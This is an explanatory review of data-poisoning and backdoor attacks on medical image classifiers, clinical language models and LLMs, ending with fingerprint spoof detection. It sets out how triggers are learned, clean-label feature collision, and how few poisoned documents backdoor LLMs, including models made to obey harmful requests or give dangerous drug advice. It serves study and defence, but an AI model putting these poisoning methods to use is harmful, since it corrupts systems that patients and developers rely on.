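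The contrast is less sharp than it first looks. The random forest, a vote among 100 decision trees, lost less than a point to flipped labels, so the attack was hard to see but did little harm. On pictures of clothing, the support vector machine lost 3.3 points to the backdoor, which a careful tester might notice. These are also small models on easy pictures, so the experiment is better evidence for the principle than for the figures to expect from a pathology network.

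Developers can detect label flipping with a test set only if the test labels are correct and they know roughly what accuracy to expect. Many developers collect all their data and then set aside a random part for testing. If the data was poisoned before that split, the test set contains flipped labels too, and logistic regression's measured accuracy would fall further, to about 67%. Splitting the data after poisoning would also help hide a backdoor, because the test set would contain images with the trigger and the attacker's label, and the tester would count the model's wrong answers on them as correct.

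Ordinary labelling errors also make poisoned data harder to detect. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* reports accidental label noise of up to 30% in some datasets. It also notes that an attack on one subset of the data is harder to detect than an attack on overall accuracy.

Flipped labels alone can plant a backdoor. Jha and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a trigger that never appeared in the training images. They first trained a model on altered pictures to give it an ordinary backdoor, and recorded how its parameters changed. They then searched for labels for the unaltered pictures that would change the parameters in nearly the same way, and kept the 1,000 strongest candidates, 2% of the training set. A model trained with these labels gave the attacker's label to 99.4% of images with the trigger, and its accuracy on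 images without the trigger fell by 1.8 percentage points.

Flipping the labels probably works because ordinary pictures contain faint traces of the trigger pattern. Simply relabelling the pictures that most resembled the trigger worked less well. The attacker only needs to control the labels, but designing the attack takes similar training data and some idea of the developer's network. An outside company that annotates slides would have both the images and the labels. Nobody appears to have tried this on pathology images, where tiles look much more alike than photographs of trucks and deer.

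### How a network learns a backdoor

Suppose a developer has 10,000 tissue tiles, half tumour and half normal. An attacker adds the same small pattern to 100 of the tumour tiles and labels them normal, which gives a poisoning rate of 1%.

Partway through training, the network has learned to recognise tumour tissue. It gives tumour tiles a score of 3, which corresponds to a 95% probability of tumour, and normal tiles a score of −3, which corresponds to 5%. Each of the 9,900 unaltered tiles then adds about 0.05 to the loss, for a total of 481. Each of the 100 altered tiles adds about 3.05, because the network gives its label a probability of only about 5%. The altered tiles add 305 in total, so 1% of the tiles account for 39% of the loss.

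The network could reduce that loss by becoming less sure about tumours in general. If every tumour tile scored 0, the altered tiles would cost 236 less, but the 4,900 honest tumour tiles would cost about 3,160 more. It could memorise the 100 tiles one by one, which requires 100 separate adjustments. Or it could learn one rule about the pattern. Write the score as

score = tissue score + a · t

where t is 1 if the pattern is present and 0 if not, and a is a parameter that starts at zero. Setting a to −6 turns a score of 3 into −3, and the altered tiles then cost 5 in total instead of 305. The honest tiles cost exactly what they did before.

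Gradient descent leads directly to this rule. For cross-entropy loss, the gradient for a is the sum of (p − y) · t over all tiles. Unaltered tiles have t = 0 and contribute nothing, so none of them counteracts the rule. Each altered tile has p = 0.95, y = 0 and t = 1, so it adds 0.95 to the gradient, and each training step lowers a.

The pattern should be rare in honest data and the same in every altered tile. If 100 altered tiles each carried a different pattern, training would spread its effect over 100 parameters, and each would get a hundredth of the total update. The model stays accurate on clean tiles because a · t is zero without the pattern, so the prediction depends only on the tissue score. This also makes the rule easy to learn. When the attacker later adds the pattern to a tumour tile, the predicted probability of tumour falls from 95% to 5%.

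A real network has no ready-made input t, so it has to build a detector for the pattern out of filters that it also uses for tissue. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) describes a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. Triggered images looked like their true class at the input, but by the last layer before the output, their features had moved close to the average of the attacker's class.

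Correctly labelled examples of the attacked class also help make the backdoor precise. In the handwritten-digit experiments of *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), adding correctly labelled digits of the same kind as the poisoned ones tied the wrong answer to the trigger. The 4,900 correctly labelled tumour tiles in the tile example have the same effect, because training penalises the model for misclassifying tumours that lack the pattern. A developer who adds good data to suspect data may therefore make a backdoor more precise rather than remove it, at least if enough poisoned examples remain.

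Poisoning sometimes lowers clean accuracy. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports a backdoor in PneumoniaMNIST, a small public set of chest X-rays. With 10% of the data poisoned, average clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 75.6%, and its spread between training runs grew from 3 points to 16. The large spread suggests that some runs went badly wrong while others were nearly normal. According to Zhao and colleagues, clean accuracy usually survives because deep networks are large enough to memorise unusual examples without disturbing the rest, but the altered images are no longer unusual when they make up a tenth of a small dataset.

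### Backdoors in medical models

The best-measured case in pathology involves PLIP, a foundation model trained on pathology images and their captions. PLIP converts images and sentences into lists of features. To classify a tile, it compares the tile's features with those of sentences such as "A histopathology image of [tissue type]", one for each tissue type, and picks the closest match by cosine similarity. A hospital can adapt PLIP with little computation through prompt learning, which replaces the fixed wording with a few learned numbers and leaves the model unchanged.

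In *BAPLe*, Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor during this step. They used 288 images of bowel tissue, 32 for each of nine types, and poisoned 8 of them. They report this as 5%, but 8 of 288 is 2.8%. The trigger combined a small visible patch with faint noise over the whole image, at an ε of 8 on the 0–255 scale. They optimized the noise and the prompt together so that images with the trigger would match the attacker's chosen class. The adapted model classified 91.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 90.8% without an attack, and assigned 99.9% of images with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class.

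Clean accuracy held up less well on MedCLIP, a chest X-ray model, where the same method lowered it from 58.5% to 47.2% on one dataset.

BAPLe assumes an attacker who controls the images, the labels and the training. Hanif and colleagues imagine a dishonest company that a hospital pays to prepare a prompt. The company could supply any prompt, so the poisoned images matter less than the finding that the hospital's own tests on ordinary tiles would show nothing wrong. Some of the 99.9% success rate may also come from evasion rather than the backdoor, because optimised noise can fool a model that nobody has poisoned, as the universal pattern for pathology models did at an ε of 20. The 82.8% success rate with the patch alone is a better estimate of the backdoor's contribution. Testing the same noise on a model with an unpoisoned prompt would show how much of the rest is evasion.

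MedCLIP's training method makes it vulnerable to mislabeled images. Many X-rays have a diagnosis but no written report, so its developers paired each image with any report that carried the same diagnosis. One wrong label therefore matches an image with many wrong reports. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024) exploited this in *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models* by adding a trigger to some X-rays, changing their labels and training MedCLIP further on a mix of altered and unaltered images. The attack mostly failed when the program processed one image at a time, because there were no other reports to mismatch. With batches of four, it was almost as effective as it was at its peak.

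On X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19, a patch that blended into its surroundings succeeded 98.2% of the time in one version of MedCLIP. On a pneumonia dataset, similar patches succeeded 51% and 34% of the time in the two versions tested, no better than guessing between two classes. Jin and colleagues suggest that the patch was too well hidden for the model to pick up. Making a trigger harder for people to see may also make it harder for the network to learn.

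Jin and colleagues also tried a stronger attacker, who retrains the model with an extra loss that pushes the features of triggered images away from their normal place, and then republishes it. On the COVID-19 images, this raised the attack's success rate only from 98.2% to 99.5%, so control of the data and labels was already enough. The retraining mainly helped accuracy on clean images, which rose from 75.2% to 79.7%. It is unclear how much of the data was poisoned, because the paper gives 0.05% in its summary, 0.5% in its results for one type of trigger and 5% in its conclusion. The attack therefore can't be compared with others on how much data the attacker must poison.

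A patch is easy to find if someone looks for it. *FIBA* (2021) instead hides the trigger in the frequencies of the image. A Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The phases largely determine where edges and outlines fall, so FIBA leaves them unchanged and mixes some of the amplitudes of a second image into the medical image. This shifts the contrast slightly but keeps the anatomy in place. The attack therefore also works for segmentation models, which trace a structure pixel by pixel and whose outlines a cruder trigger might distort.

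Results with frequency triggers vary widely. When Hanif and colleagues used FIBA to poison a fully retrained PLIP, the attack succeeded on only 36.7% of triggered images. In the MedCLIP experiments, a similar trigger succeeded 91% to 100% of the time. One likely reason is that PLIP was trained on only a handful of poisoned images, too few to learn a diffuse change in contrast. The MedCLIP tests also had two classes instead of nine, so a confused model would more often choose the attacker's class by chance. The frequency trigger is less visible than a patch, but in one MedCLIP test it left the model with only 63.8% accuracy on clean images, compared with 78.6% for a patch, which makes the poisoned model more suspicious.

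A trigger can be a pattern of missing values rather than a change to an image or a recorded value. In *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) attacked models that predict whether a patient in intensive care will die in hospital. The models take as input 17 measurements, such as blood pressure, for each of the first 48 hours. Staff don't take every measurement every hour, so on average 57% of the 816 values are missing. Software fills the gaps with earlier or standard values and gives the model a second table, the mask, which records with a 1 or a 0 whether each value was measured.

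Joe and colleagues used one particular mask, or pattern of missing entries, as the trigger. They deleted or filled in entries to produce it, reversed the patient's outcome label, and put the altered records into the training data. To make the mask look natural, they generated it with a network trained on real masks. At a poisoning rate of 0.4%, a linear model gave the attacker's prediction for 98% of triggered records. An earlier attack that altered the measurements themselves needed a rate of 3%. Joe and colleagues attribute the difference to the mask being the same in every record, whereas the earlier trigger varied. This explanation fits the account of the 100 tiles.

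The attacker could also choose which patients to target. To limit the backdoor to patients over 80 kg, the researchers added the trigger to heavier patients' records and gave them a false label. They also added it to some lighter patients' records but kept the true label. The models then learned to respond to the trigger mainly in patients over 80 kg.

Performance on clean data barely changed at 2% poisoning but dropped at 5% when the aim was to hide deaths. Only 13.5% of the training patients had died. If all the poisoned records came from that group, poisoning 5% of the data would alter more than a third of the group's records and leave too few unaltered ones for the model to learn from. The same limit would apply to any rare disease.

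| Attack | Model and data | Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy under attack | Attack success | What the attacker controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAPLe (Hanif and colleagues) | PLIP, nine types of bowel tissue | 2.8% | 91.3% (90.8% without attack) | 99.9% | Images, labels, training |
| FIBA, as tested by Hanif and colleagues | PLIP, nine types of bowel tissue | 2.8% | 90.3% (93.9% without attack) | 36.7% | Images, labels |
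| Patch and false labels (Jin and colleagues) | MedCLIP, COVID-19 X-rays | Unclear | 75.2% | 98.2% | Images, labels |
| The same with altered training (Jin and colleagues) | MedCLIP, COVID-19 X-rays | Unclear | 79.7% | 99.5% | Images, labels, training |
| Missing values (Joe and colleagues) | Linear model, intensive-care records | 0.4% | Nearly unchanged | 98% | Records, labels |

The missing-value attack is the most convincing example of data poisoning in the strict sense, because the attacker only had to alter records and labels, and the victim trained the model. It works only if the developer gives the mask to the model, which not all developers do. As with evasion, anyone who can add the trigger to a patient's data has other ways to cause harm, but the trigger can be a small edit that is the same for every patient.

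### Poison with correct labels

In all five of those attacks, a specialist who checked the poisoned examples one by one could have found that the labels were wrong. In clean-label poisoning, every altered image has a label that looks correct, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack. The attacker changes only how the network represents the image.

The best-known method is feature collision. Let φ(x) be the list of features that a network computes from image x. The attacker picks a target t, say a tumour image that the finished model should call normal, and a base image b of normal tissue. The attacker then looks for a poisoned image x that minimises

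‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term pulls the features of x towards those of the tumour image. The second keeps the pixels of x close to those of the normal image, and β sets the balance between the two terms. A pathologist who looks at the result sees normal tissue and correctly labels it normal.

The developer then trains a classifier on the features. To classify the poisoned images as normal, the classifier has to put the region around φ(t) on the normal side of its boundary, so it classifies the target as normal too. The attacker does not alter the target image, so it contains no trigger to find when the model misclassifies it.

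An attacker may need only a few poisoned images because they all affect the same small region of the model's feature space. According to *SORA* (2026), PathMNIST, a public benchmark for pathology models, has 107,180 small images of bowel tissue in nine classes, of which 89,996 are for training. Suppose an attacker altered 50 training images of normal tissue so that their features nearly matched those of one tumour image. The altered images would make up 0.056% of the training data but might well be the majority of the examples whose features lie closest to the target. Overall accuracy would hardly change, since the attack affects one image and its near neighbours.

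The attacker must alter some images but does not need to change their labels or control the training. The attacker must also know φ or have a network that computes similar features. That used to be a strong assumption, but many pathology groups now build on the same few downloadable foundation models and often leave their parameters fixed. If the developer retrains the whole network, the features shift and may no longer collide. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, also tested their defence against gradient matching, which crafts images whose training gradient points the same way as the gradient of the attacker's goal. This attack approximates the two-level problem one training step at a time and relies less on fixed features.

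A harder requirement for a medical attacker is having the target image before training ends. Most patients whose scans a model will read have not had their biopsy by then. The attack could work against a stored scan that the hospital plans to reprocess, or a known test case used to decide whether a product is approved, but not against a specific future patient. To hide the cancer on a whole slide, the attacker may also have to collide with every tumour tile on it.

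Human inspection is a weak safeguard against poisoned images. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators looked for poisoned images from 16 attacks. They missed over 86% of those with altered features and unchanged labels, which is close to chance. Pathologists might do better or worse on tissue images, but they would be looking for changes designed to be invisible, in images whose diagnoses are correct.

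Backdoor attacks can also use clean labels, as four of the seven that Han and colleagues tested do. The attacker alters only images that already belong to the desired class, and the network learns to associate the trigger with that class. This is harder than planting a plain backdoor because the network can learn to predict each altered tile's label from the tissue, so it relies less on the trigger.

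### Triggers that nobody planted

Suppose one hospital, a cancer centre, sends mostly tumour slides, and its scanner leaves a faint line on the images. Of 10,000 training tiles, 100 have the line, and 95 of those show tumour. The network may learn to associate the line with cancer, even though nobody has tampered with the data.

The arithmetic is the same as for the planted pattern, except that t now marks the line. At the start of training, when the network gives every tile a probability of 50%, the 100 tiles push the parameter a towards tumour with a combined strength of 45, compared with 50 towards normal for the planted pattern. Once the network can classify tiles by their tissue, the planted pattern's push grows to 95, because the tissue contradicts the false labels and only the pattern can explain them. The line's push shrinks to about 4, because the tissue already explains nearly all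 of the labels. An accidental trigger should therefore be weaker than a planted one, and strongest where the tissue is hard to classify.

Jin and colleagues go further and call many medical datasets intrinsically "poisoned", because the images often contain patch-like marks and the labels are often wrong. But a mark becomes a trigger only if it appears with one label much more often than with the others. If the labeling errors fall at random among marked and unmarked images, their effects largely cancel.

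There is some evidence that pathology models use such cues, though it is weaker than it seems. In *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks Analysis* (2026), networks that reached up to 98.7% accuracy on PathMNIST still scored between about 82% and 90% on crops of 20 × 20 pixels. The study suggests that they rely on features with no medical meaning. But the crops still contain tissue, and in the standard version of PathMNIST, with images of 28 × 28 pixels, each crop keeps about half of the image. The study also notes that staining and colour are consistent within each class, which is more troubling because a network could learn the stain instead of the disease.

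Testing on an ordinary test set does not measure the effect of a planted trigger, because the trigger is absent from those images. An accidental trigger such as the scanner's line appears in any test set drawn from the same hospitals, and relying on it improves the model's results there. The model does worse at a new hospital, where the line is missing or goes with a different mix of patients.

Whether the line from the faulty scanner counts as an attack depends on what people do. If nobody intended it, the model is biased, not poisoned. If someone notices that the model relies on the line and adds it to a healthy patient's scan, that is an evasion attack. If a contributor deliberately sends tumour slides through the faulty scanner and normal slides through a good one, that is poisoning, even though every image is genuine and every label is true. The model would learn the same rule in each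 case, so investigators could not tell the cases apart by examining it. They would need records of which scanner produced each slide image and who decided which slides to send.

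## How many poisoned examples an attack needs

The medical attacks with a known poisoning rate altered between 0.4% and 2.8% of the training data. If an attack always needs a certain share of the data, developers can protect a model by collecting more clean examples, because the attacker would have to add more poisoned ones. The opposing claim is that only the number of poisoned examples matters, and that a few hundred are enough no matter how large the training set is.

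### Counts and rates

If k of the N examples in a training set are poisoned, the poisoning rate is k/N. For example, 250 poisoned examples in a million is a rate of 0.025%. The table converts between counts and rates for four training sets, the last of which is hypothetical.

| Training set | Examples | 250 poisoned, as a rate | A rate of 0.1%, as a count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small set for adapting a model that answers questions about pictures | 3,000 | 8.3% | 3 |
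| PathMNIST, training part | 89,996 | 0.28% | 90 |
| CAMELYON tissue tiles | 302,436 | 0.083% | 302 |
| Pool from 50 hospitals | 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 1,000 |

A poisoning rate of 0.1% can mean three examples or a thousand, depending on the size of the training set. To find out whether the count or the rate matters, researchers have to keep the number of poisoned examples fixed and vary the amount of clean data. Varying the rate in a training set of fixed size can't separate the two, because the count changes too.

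### The 250-document experiment

The best evidence comes from large language models. They learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), first from a vast body of general text (pretraining) and then from a smaller set of examples for a particular job (fine-tuning).

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest test so far of poisoned pretraining, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest and 260 billion for the largest. The other half, all of the two smallest sizes, were trained on half or double that ratio. Each training set contained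 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random.

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues designed the attack to make the model write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise. They measured gibberish by perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. A model that gives 50 tokens equal probability has a perplexity of 50. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

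The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but was no better protected. Anthropic's published charts even suggest that the larger models were more vulnerable, since with 250 documents perplexity rose by about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the two largest.

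The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Earlier research had let the attacker control 0.1% of the training text. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

The pattern held for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far. They then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the same switch, with training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

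In a third test they fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. A formula fitted to the results gives the attack success rate for k poisoned examples in a set of n:

attack success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k)

By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The number needed grows with the training set, but very slowly, which is why the paper's title uses the term "near-constant". Souly and colleagues caution that different formulas could fit the same results, so this one is unreliable far outside the sizes they tested.

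Backdoors that make a model produce gibberish are relatively easy to plant. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that insert flaws into computer code or bypass a model's safety training. It also notes that nobody knows whether the pattern continues in models larger than 13 billion parameters, a small size by current standards.

### Why honest data may not dilute a trigger

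The example of the 100 altered tumour tiles suggests an explanation, because only those tiles move the parameter a that responds to the pattern. If the program averages the gradient over batches of B tiles, each altered tile at first moves a by about 0.95η/B. Over E passes through the data, k altered tiles move it by about

0.95 · η · k · E / B

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs does not depend on the size of the training set, N. Ten times as much clean data makes training ten times longer, but the poisoned examples have the same total effect on the model.

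This depends on the developer making the same number of passes over the data. Some developers train for a fixed number of steps, T, so the program draws T · B tiles, of which about T · B · k/N are poisoned. With ten times as much honest data, the model trains on about a tenth as many poisoned tiles, so the poisoning rate matters. Souly and colleagues trained longer when they had more text, so their models all processed the same number of poisoned documents. Their result might not hold for an image classifier trained for a fixed number of steps.

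The argument also fails when there is no trigger. Suppose an attacker wants a model to give a false answer to an ordinary medical question. Honest examples now address the same question and pull the other way. If a share q of the examples on that question give the false answer, and the model gives it with probability p, the average loss is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

Training loss is smallest when the model's probability of giving the false answer (p) equals the share of training examples on that question that contain it (q), so the model learns to give the false answer about as often as it saw it. The attack therefore depends on q, which can be large even when poisoned examples are a tiny share of the whole training set. Adding clean examples on the question lowers q and weakens the attack.

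### False medical advice

The best-known study of medical misinformation tested an attack of this second kind. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) planted false medical information in The Pile, a large public dataset for training language models. They found that misinformation making up about 0.001% of the training tokens was enough to produce a harmful model. False medical advice is more harmful than gibberish, which a user would notice at once, because it can look like any other answer and reach people who never typed a trigger.

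The 0.001% figure is about six times the poisoned share of the training data for the largest model in the 250-document experiment. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, it would be 2.6 million tokens, or about 1,500 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. A result from one training set can't show whether an attack on a larger one would need the same number of poisoned documents or the same share.

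It is also consistent with the argument about dilution. Alber and colleagues counted how often medical terms occur in The Pile. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common, and the names of specific drugs were among the rarest. A few false articles about a rarely mentioned drug could outnumber the accurate ones while making up a negligible part of the dataset. The same number of false articles about high blood pressure would probably have much less effect.

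Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, poisoned the fine-tuning stage instead. They paired real patient notes with harmful answers that discouraged vaccination, recommended dangerous drug combinations or ordered unnecessary scans. OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended vaccination for 99.5% of test patients after fine-tuning on ordinary answers, and for 20.4% after fine-tuning on poisoned ones. Dangerous drug combinations rose from 0.5% to 60.2% of its answers, and from 5.5% to 94.5% in Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters.

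These attacks needed much more than a small share of poisoned examples. Yang and colleagues report that harmful answers became more common as the poisoned share grew. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were poisoned. The attack appears to have used no secret trigger phrase, so the honest examples directly counteracted the harmful ones, and the loss formula predicts that the effect would then depend on the poisoned share. The evidence is not conclusive, because if the fine-tuning set had a fixed size, the number of poisoned examples rose along with their share.

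Yang and colleagues also gave the poisoned versions of GPT-4o standard tests of medical knowledge and judged that they scored on the same level as the cleanly trained versions. Most scores were close, but the version trained to recommend dangerous drugs scored 61.2% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, compared with 67.7% for its clean counterpart. That gap is about three times its standard error, so a developer who knew what score to expect might have noticed it.

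Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, attacked BioGPT, a language model trained on biomedical text. They fine-tuned one version on 65,000 anonymised notes about breast cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic. To poison the models, they had GPT-3.5 write fluent answers to medical questions and include a chosen term in each answer. One answer recommends mesna, a drug that protects the bladder during some chemotherapy, when the right answer is Tylenol for pain. The poisoned models mentioned the chosen terms much more often than the clean ones did, but scored almost the same on automatic measures of fluency.

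Das and colleagues also planted false associations by editing the model's parameters directly. This requires no poisoned examples, but the edited models wrote less coherent answers. The number of examples needed therefore limits only attackers who can alter the training data but not the model.

### From documents to medical images

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (November 2025), Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues extended the claim to healthcare AI in general. They argue that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a model regardless of the size of its training set, with success rates above 60%.

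One argument starts from the premise that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples, and that similar numbers suffice for language models, image classifiers and programs that learn by trial and error. Hospitals collect training data at many points, where technicians, analysts and research coordinators can add samples as part of their jobs. One of them could add a few hundred poisoned samples over weeks or months. The developer would probably not notice the attack, because quality checks are meant to catch accidental mistakes and ordinary test sets lack the trigger.

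In one example, 50 institutions each contribute 20,000 samples to a shared training set. If 250 of one institution's samples are poisoned, they make up 1.25% of its data but only 0.025% of the total. In another example, 250 poisoned images among a million cause a hospital's software to miss early lung cancers in patients from certain ethnic groups.

Both examples are hypothetical, as are the eight attack scenarios that Abtahi and colleagues analyse. In the journal version, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) rate their confidence in five of the scenarios as "medium" and in three as "low". They rate none "high", which would mean that experiments relevant to healthcare directly support the scenario.

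The weakest step is applying a result about text to images. The lung-cancer example has 250 poisoned images and the language-model experiment had 250 poisoned documents, but a document contains far more poison than an image. Each poisoned document contained at least 400 random tokens, and the model learned from its prediction of every one, so the 250 documents supplied at least 100,000 poisoned predictions. In an ordinary image classifier, 250 poisoned images supply only 250 wrong labels on each pass through the data.

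Abtahi and colleagues also cite separate research on images, reporting that a convolutional network needs about 200 to 400 poisoned samples whether it trains on 10,000 images or a million. If that holds for medical images, it directly supports their claim. But their evidence summary describes this research as laboratory tests on variants of CIFAR and ImageNet, two collections of everyday photographs, with some medical images. Their explanation of the effect also assumes three to five passes through the data, so that 250 poisoned samples give the model 750 to 1,250 exposures. It therefore doesn't cover training for a fixed number of steps.

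Their summary is also unreliable in places. One row covers language models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, the same range as in the 250-document experiment, but lists training sets of 1 million to 100 million tokens and success rates of 60% to 80%. If the row refers to that experiment, the training set sizes are wrong by a factor of thousands, and the experiment's main measure was perplexity, not success rate.

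The range of 100 to 500 is not a general threshold. Hanif and colleagues backdoored a pathology model with 8 poisoned images, though they also controlled the training, while 100 poisoned documents were too few in the pretraining experiment. The claim that collecting more clean data does not reliably protect against a backdoor with a trigger is more defensible. Developers would have to measure how much poisoned data their particular medical classifier can tolerate.

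### A rate at which the attack failed

Attacks that fail at a low poisoning rate seem to count against the claim. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, fine-tuned LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, so that a trigger in the picture made it reply with a fixed taunt. Their fine-tuning set had 3,000 examples. The table shows the attack success rate for three kinds of trigger, with the number of poisoned examples calculated from the poisoning rate.

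| Poisoned examples | Visible patch | Second picture faintly blended in | Invisible pattern, different in each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (50%) | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| 300 (10%) | 98.8% | 92.6% | 37.1% |
| 30 (1%) | 100% | 87.5% | 57.0% |
| 3 (0.1%) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the triggers worked when 0.1% of the 3,000 examples, or three, were poisoned. The attack may need a minimum number of poisoned examples or a minimum proportion, and this failure fits both explanations equally well. The results show only that three were too few and that, for the patch, 30 were enough. A test to separate the two explanations would have to keep the 30 poisoned examples and add clean ones until the set reached 30,000, so that 0.1% of it was poisoned.

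The table gives clearer evidence that the strength of the trigger matters. With 30 examples, the patch worked every time, while the invisible pattern worked little more than half the time. A pattern that differs from image to image gives the model less to learn from, as in the example of the altered tiles. The invisible pattern also did worse with 300 examples than with 30. Adding poisoned examples should not weaken an attack, so chance differences between training runs probably affect these figures. Two attacks that Hanif and colleagues tried on a pathology model also had very different success rates, although each used 8 poisoned images, so the number of examples needed for one trigger is a poor guide to the number needed for another.

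### Learning rate, order and later training

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the developer's settings. When Souly and colleagues raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate sixteenfold, the number required for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. The simple formula for the tiles predicts a sixteenfold drop, which is the right direction but too large.

In the Pythia experiments, the attack also needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model must take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data, so ten examples in one batch have less effect than ten spread over ten batches. A contributor whose samples are scattered through a large shared training set would get the benefit of this spread without having to arrange it.

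In fine-tuning, the attacks on Llama worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the training data. Placing them at the end also worked if there were 100 or more and the learning rate stayed constant. It mostly failed when the learning rate fell towards zero during training, a common practice, because the last examples then hardly changed the model. The effect of poisoned examples placed at the beginning faded as training continued on clean data, and after 100,000 clean examples the attack success rate was close to zero.

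Backdoors from pretraining can fade too. Pythia's switch to German weakened slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps on clean text, and the speed depended on how the poison had been mixed in. Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, without the trigger. About 100 of these examples cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought the rate on Pythia close to zero. This method requires the developer to guess which behaviour to correct, and an unexpected change of language is easier to guess than a missed tumour.

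A hospital that downloads a foundation model and fine-tunes it on its own unpoisoned slides might therefore weaken a backdoor without knowing it was there. But the language-model results suggest that fine-tuning on a few thousand ordinary examples may not remove it. If the hospital trains only a small classifier on the foundation model's features, the parameters that hold the backdoor don't change.

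## Fingerprint spoof detectors

Someone attacking a pathology model can tamper with a stored image file. In a fingerprint reader, the image normally goes straight from the sensor to the software, so the attacker has to put a physical object on the sensor.

### Two decisions and their errors

The spoof detector decides only whether the finger is real. A second program, the matcher, decides whether it belongs to the right person by comparing the print with a template stored when the owner enrolled. Matchers rely mainly on minutiae, the points where ridges end or split. A good spoof reproduces the owner's minutiae, so the matcher offers little protection against it.

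Micheletto, Orrù and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) Competition Series*, set out the standard error rates.

| Error rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| APCER | Share of spoofs that the detector takes for live fingers |
| BPCER | Share of live fingers that the detector takes for spoofs |
| False match rate | Share of other people's live fingers that the system accepts |
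| False non-match rate | Share of the owner's attempts that the system rejects |
| IAPMR or IAPAR | Share of spoofs that the complete system accepts as the owner's live finger |

APCER is the attack success rate against the detector alone, and IAPMR is the attack success rate against the complete system.

Micheletto, Marcialis and colleagues (2021), in *Fingerprint recognition with embedded software-based presentation attacks detection*, modelled a system that grants access only if both checks pass. They assumed that the result of one check does not affect the chance of passing the other, for a given kind of finger. The rates then multiply:

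owner accepted = matcher's acceptance rate for the owner × (1 − BPCER)

spoof accepted = matcher's acceptance rate for spoofs × APCER

For example, suppose a matcher accepts 98% of the owner's attempts and 80% of spoofs. Adding a detector that wrongly rejects 10% of live fingers and wrongly accepts 10% of spoofs, roughly the average error rates in the 2017 and 2019 competitions, lowers the share of spoofs accepted from 80% to 8% and the share of the owner's attempts accepted from 98% to 88%. If only one attempt in 10,000 uses a spoof, the detector wrongly rejects about 1,000 live fingers for every spoof it encounters. A phone maker that expects few attacks therefore has a reason to set the detector leniently.

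The assumption that spoof detection and matching are independent checks is doubtful for skilled attackers. A carefully made spoof may do well on both, while a spoof altered to fool the detector may lose ridge detail needed for matching.

### What the competitions found

The LivDet competitions have tested spoof detectors every two years since 2009. Each year's three best entries missed an average of 6.9% of spoofs in 2015 and 4.8% in 2019, but 27% in 2021. That year the organisers introduced ScreenSpoof, which makes spoofs from the prints people leave on their phone screens and so does not need the owner's full cooperation. Even on ordinary spoofs, made with the owner's help, the three best entries missed 17%. The organisers suspect the cause was a family of materials that appeared in the test but not in the training data.

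*LivDet2023* (Micheletto, Casula and colleagues, 2023) reported 97.5% accuracy for the best detector. On average, the submitted detectors missed 14.9% of spoofs on sensors they had trained for and 39.6% on two undisclosed sensors. This comparison overstates the effect of an unfamiliar sensor because all the spoofs on the undisclosed sensors were ScreenSpoofs, while the other tests also included ordinary spoofs.

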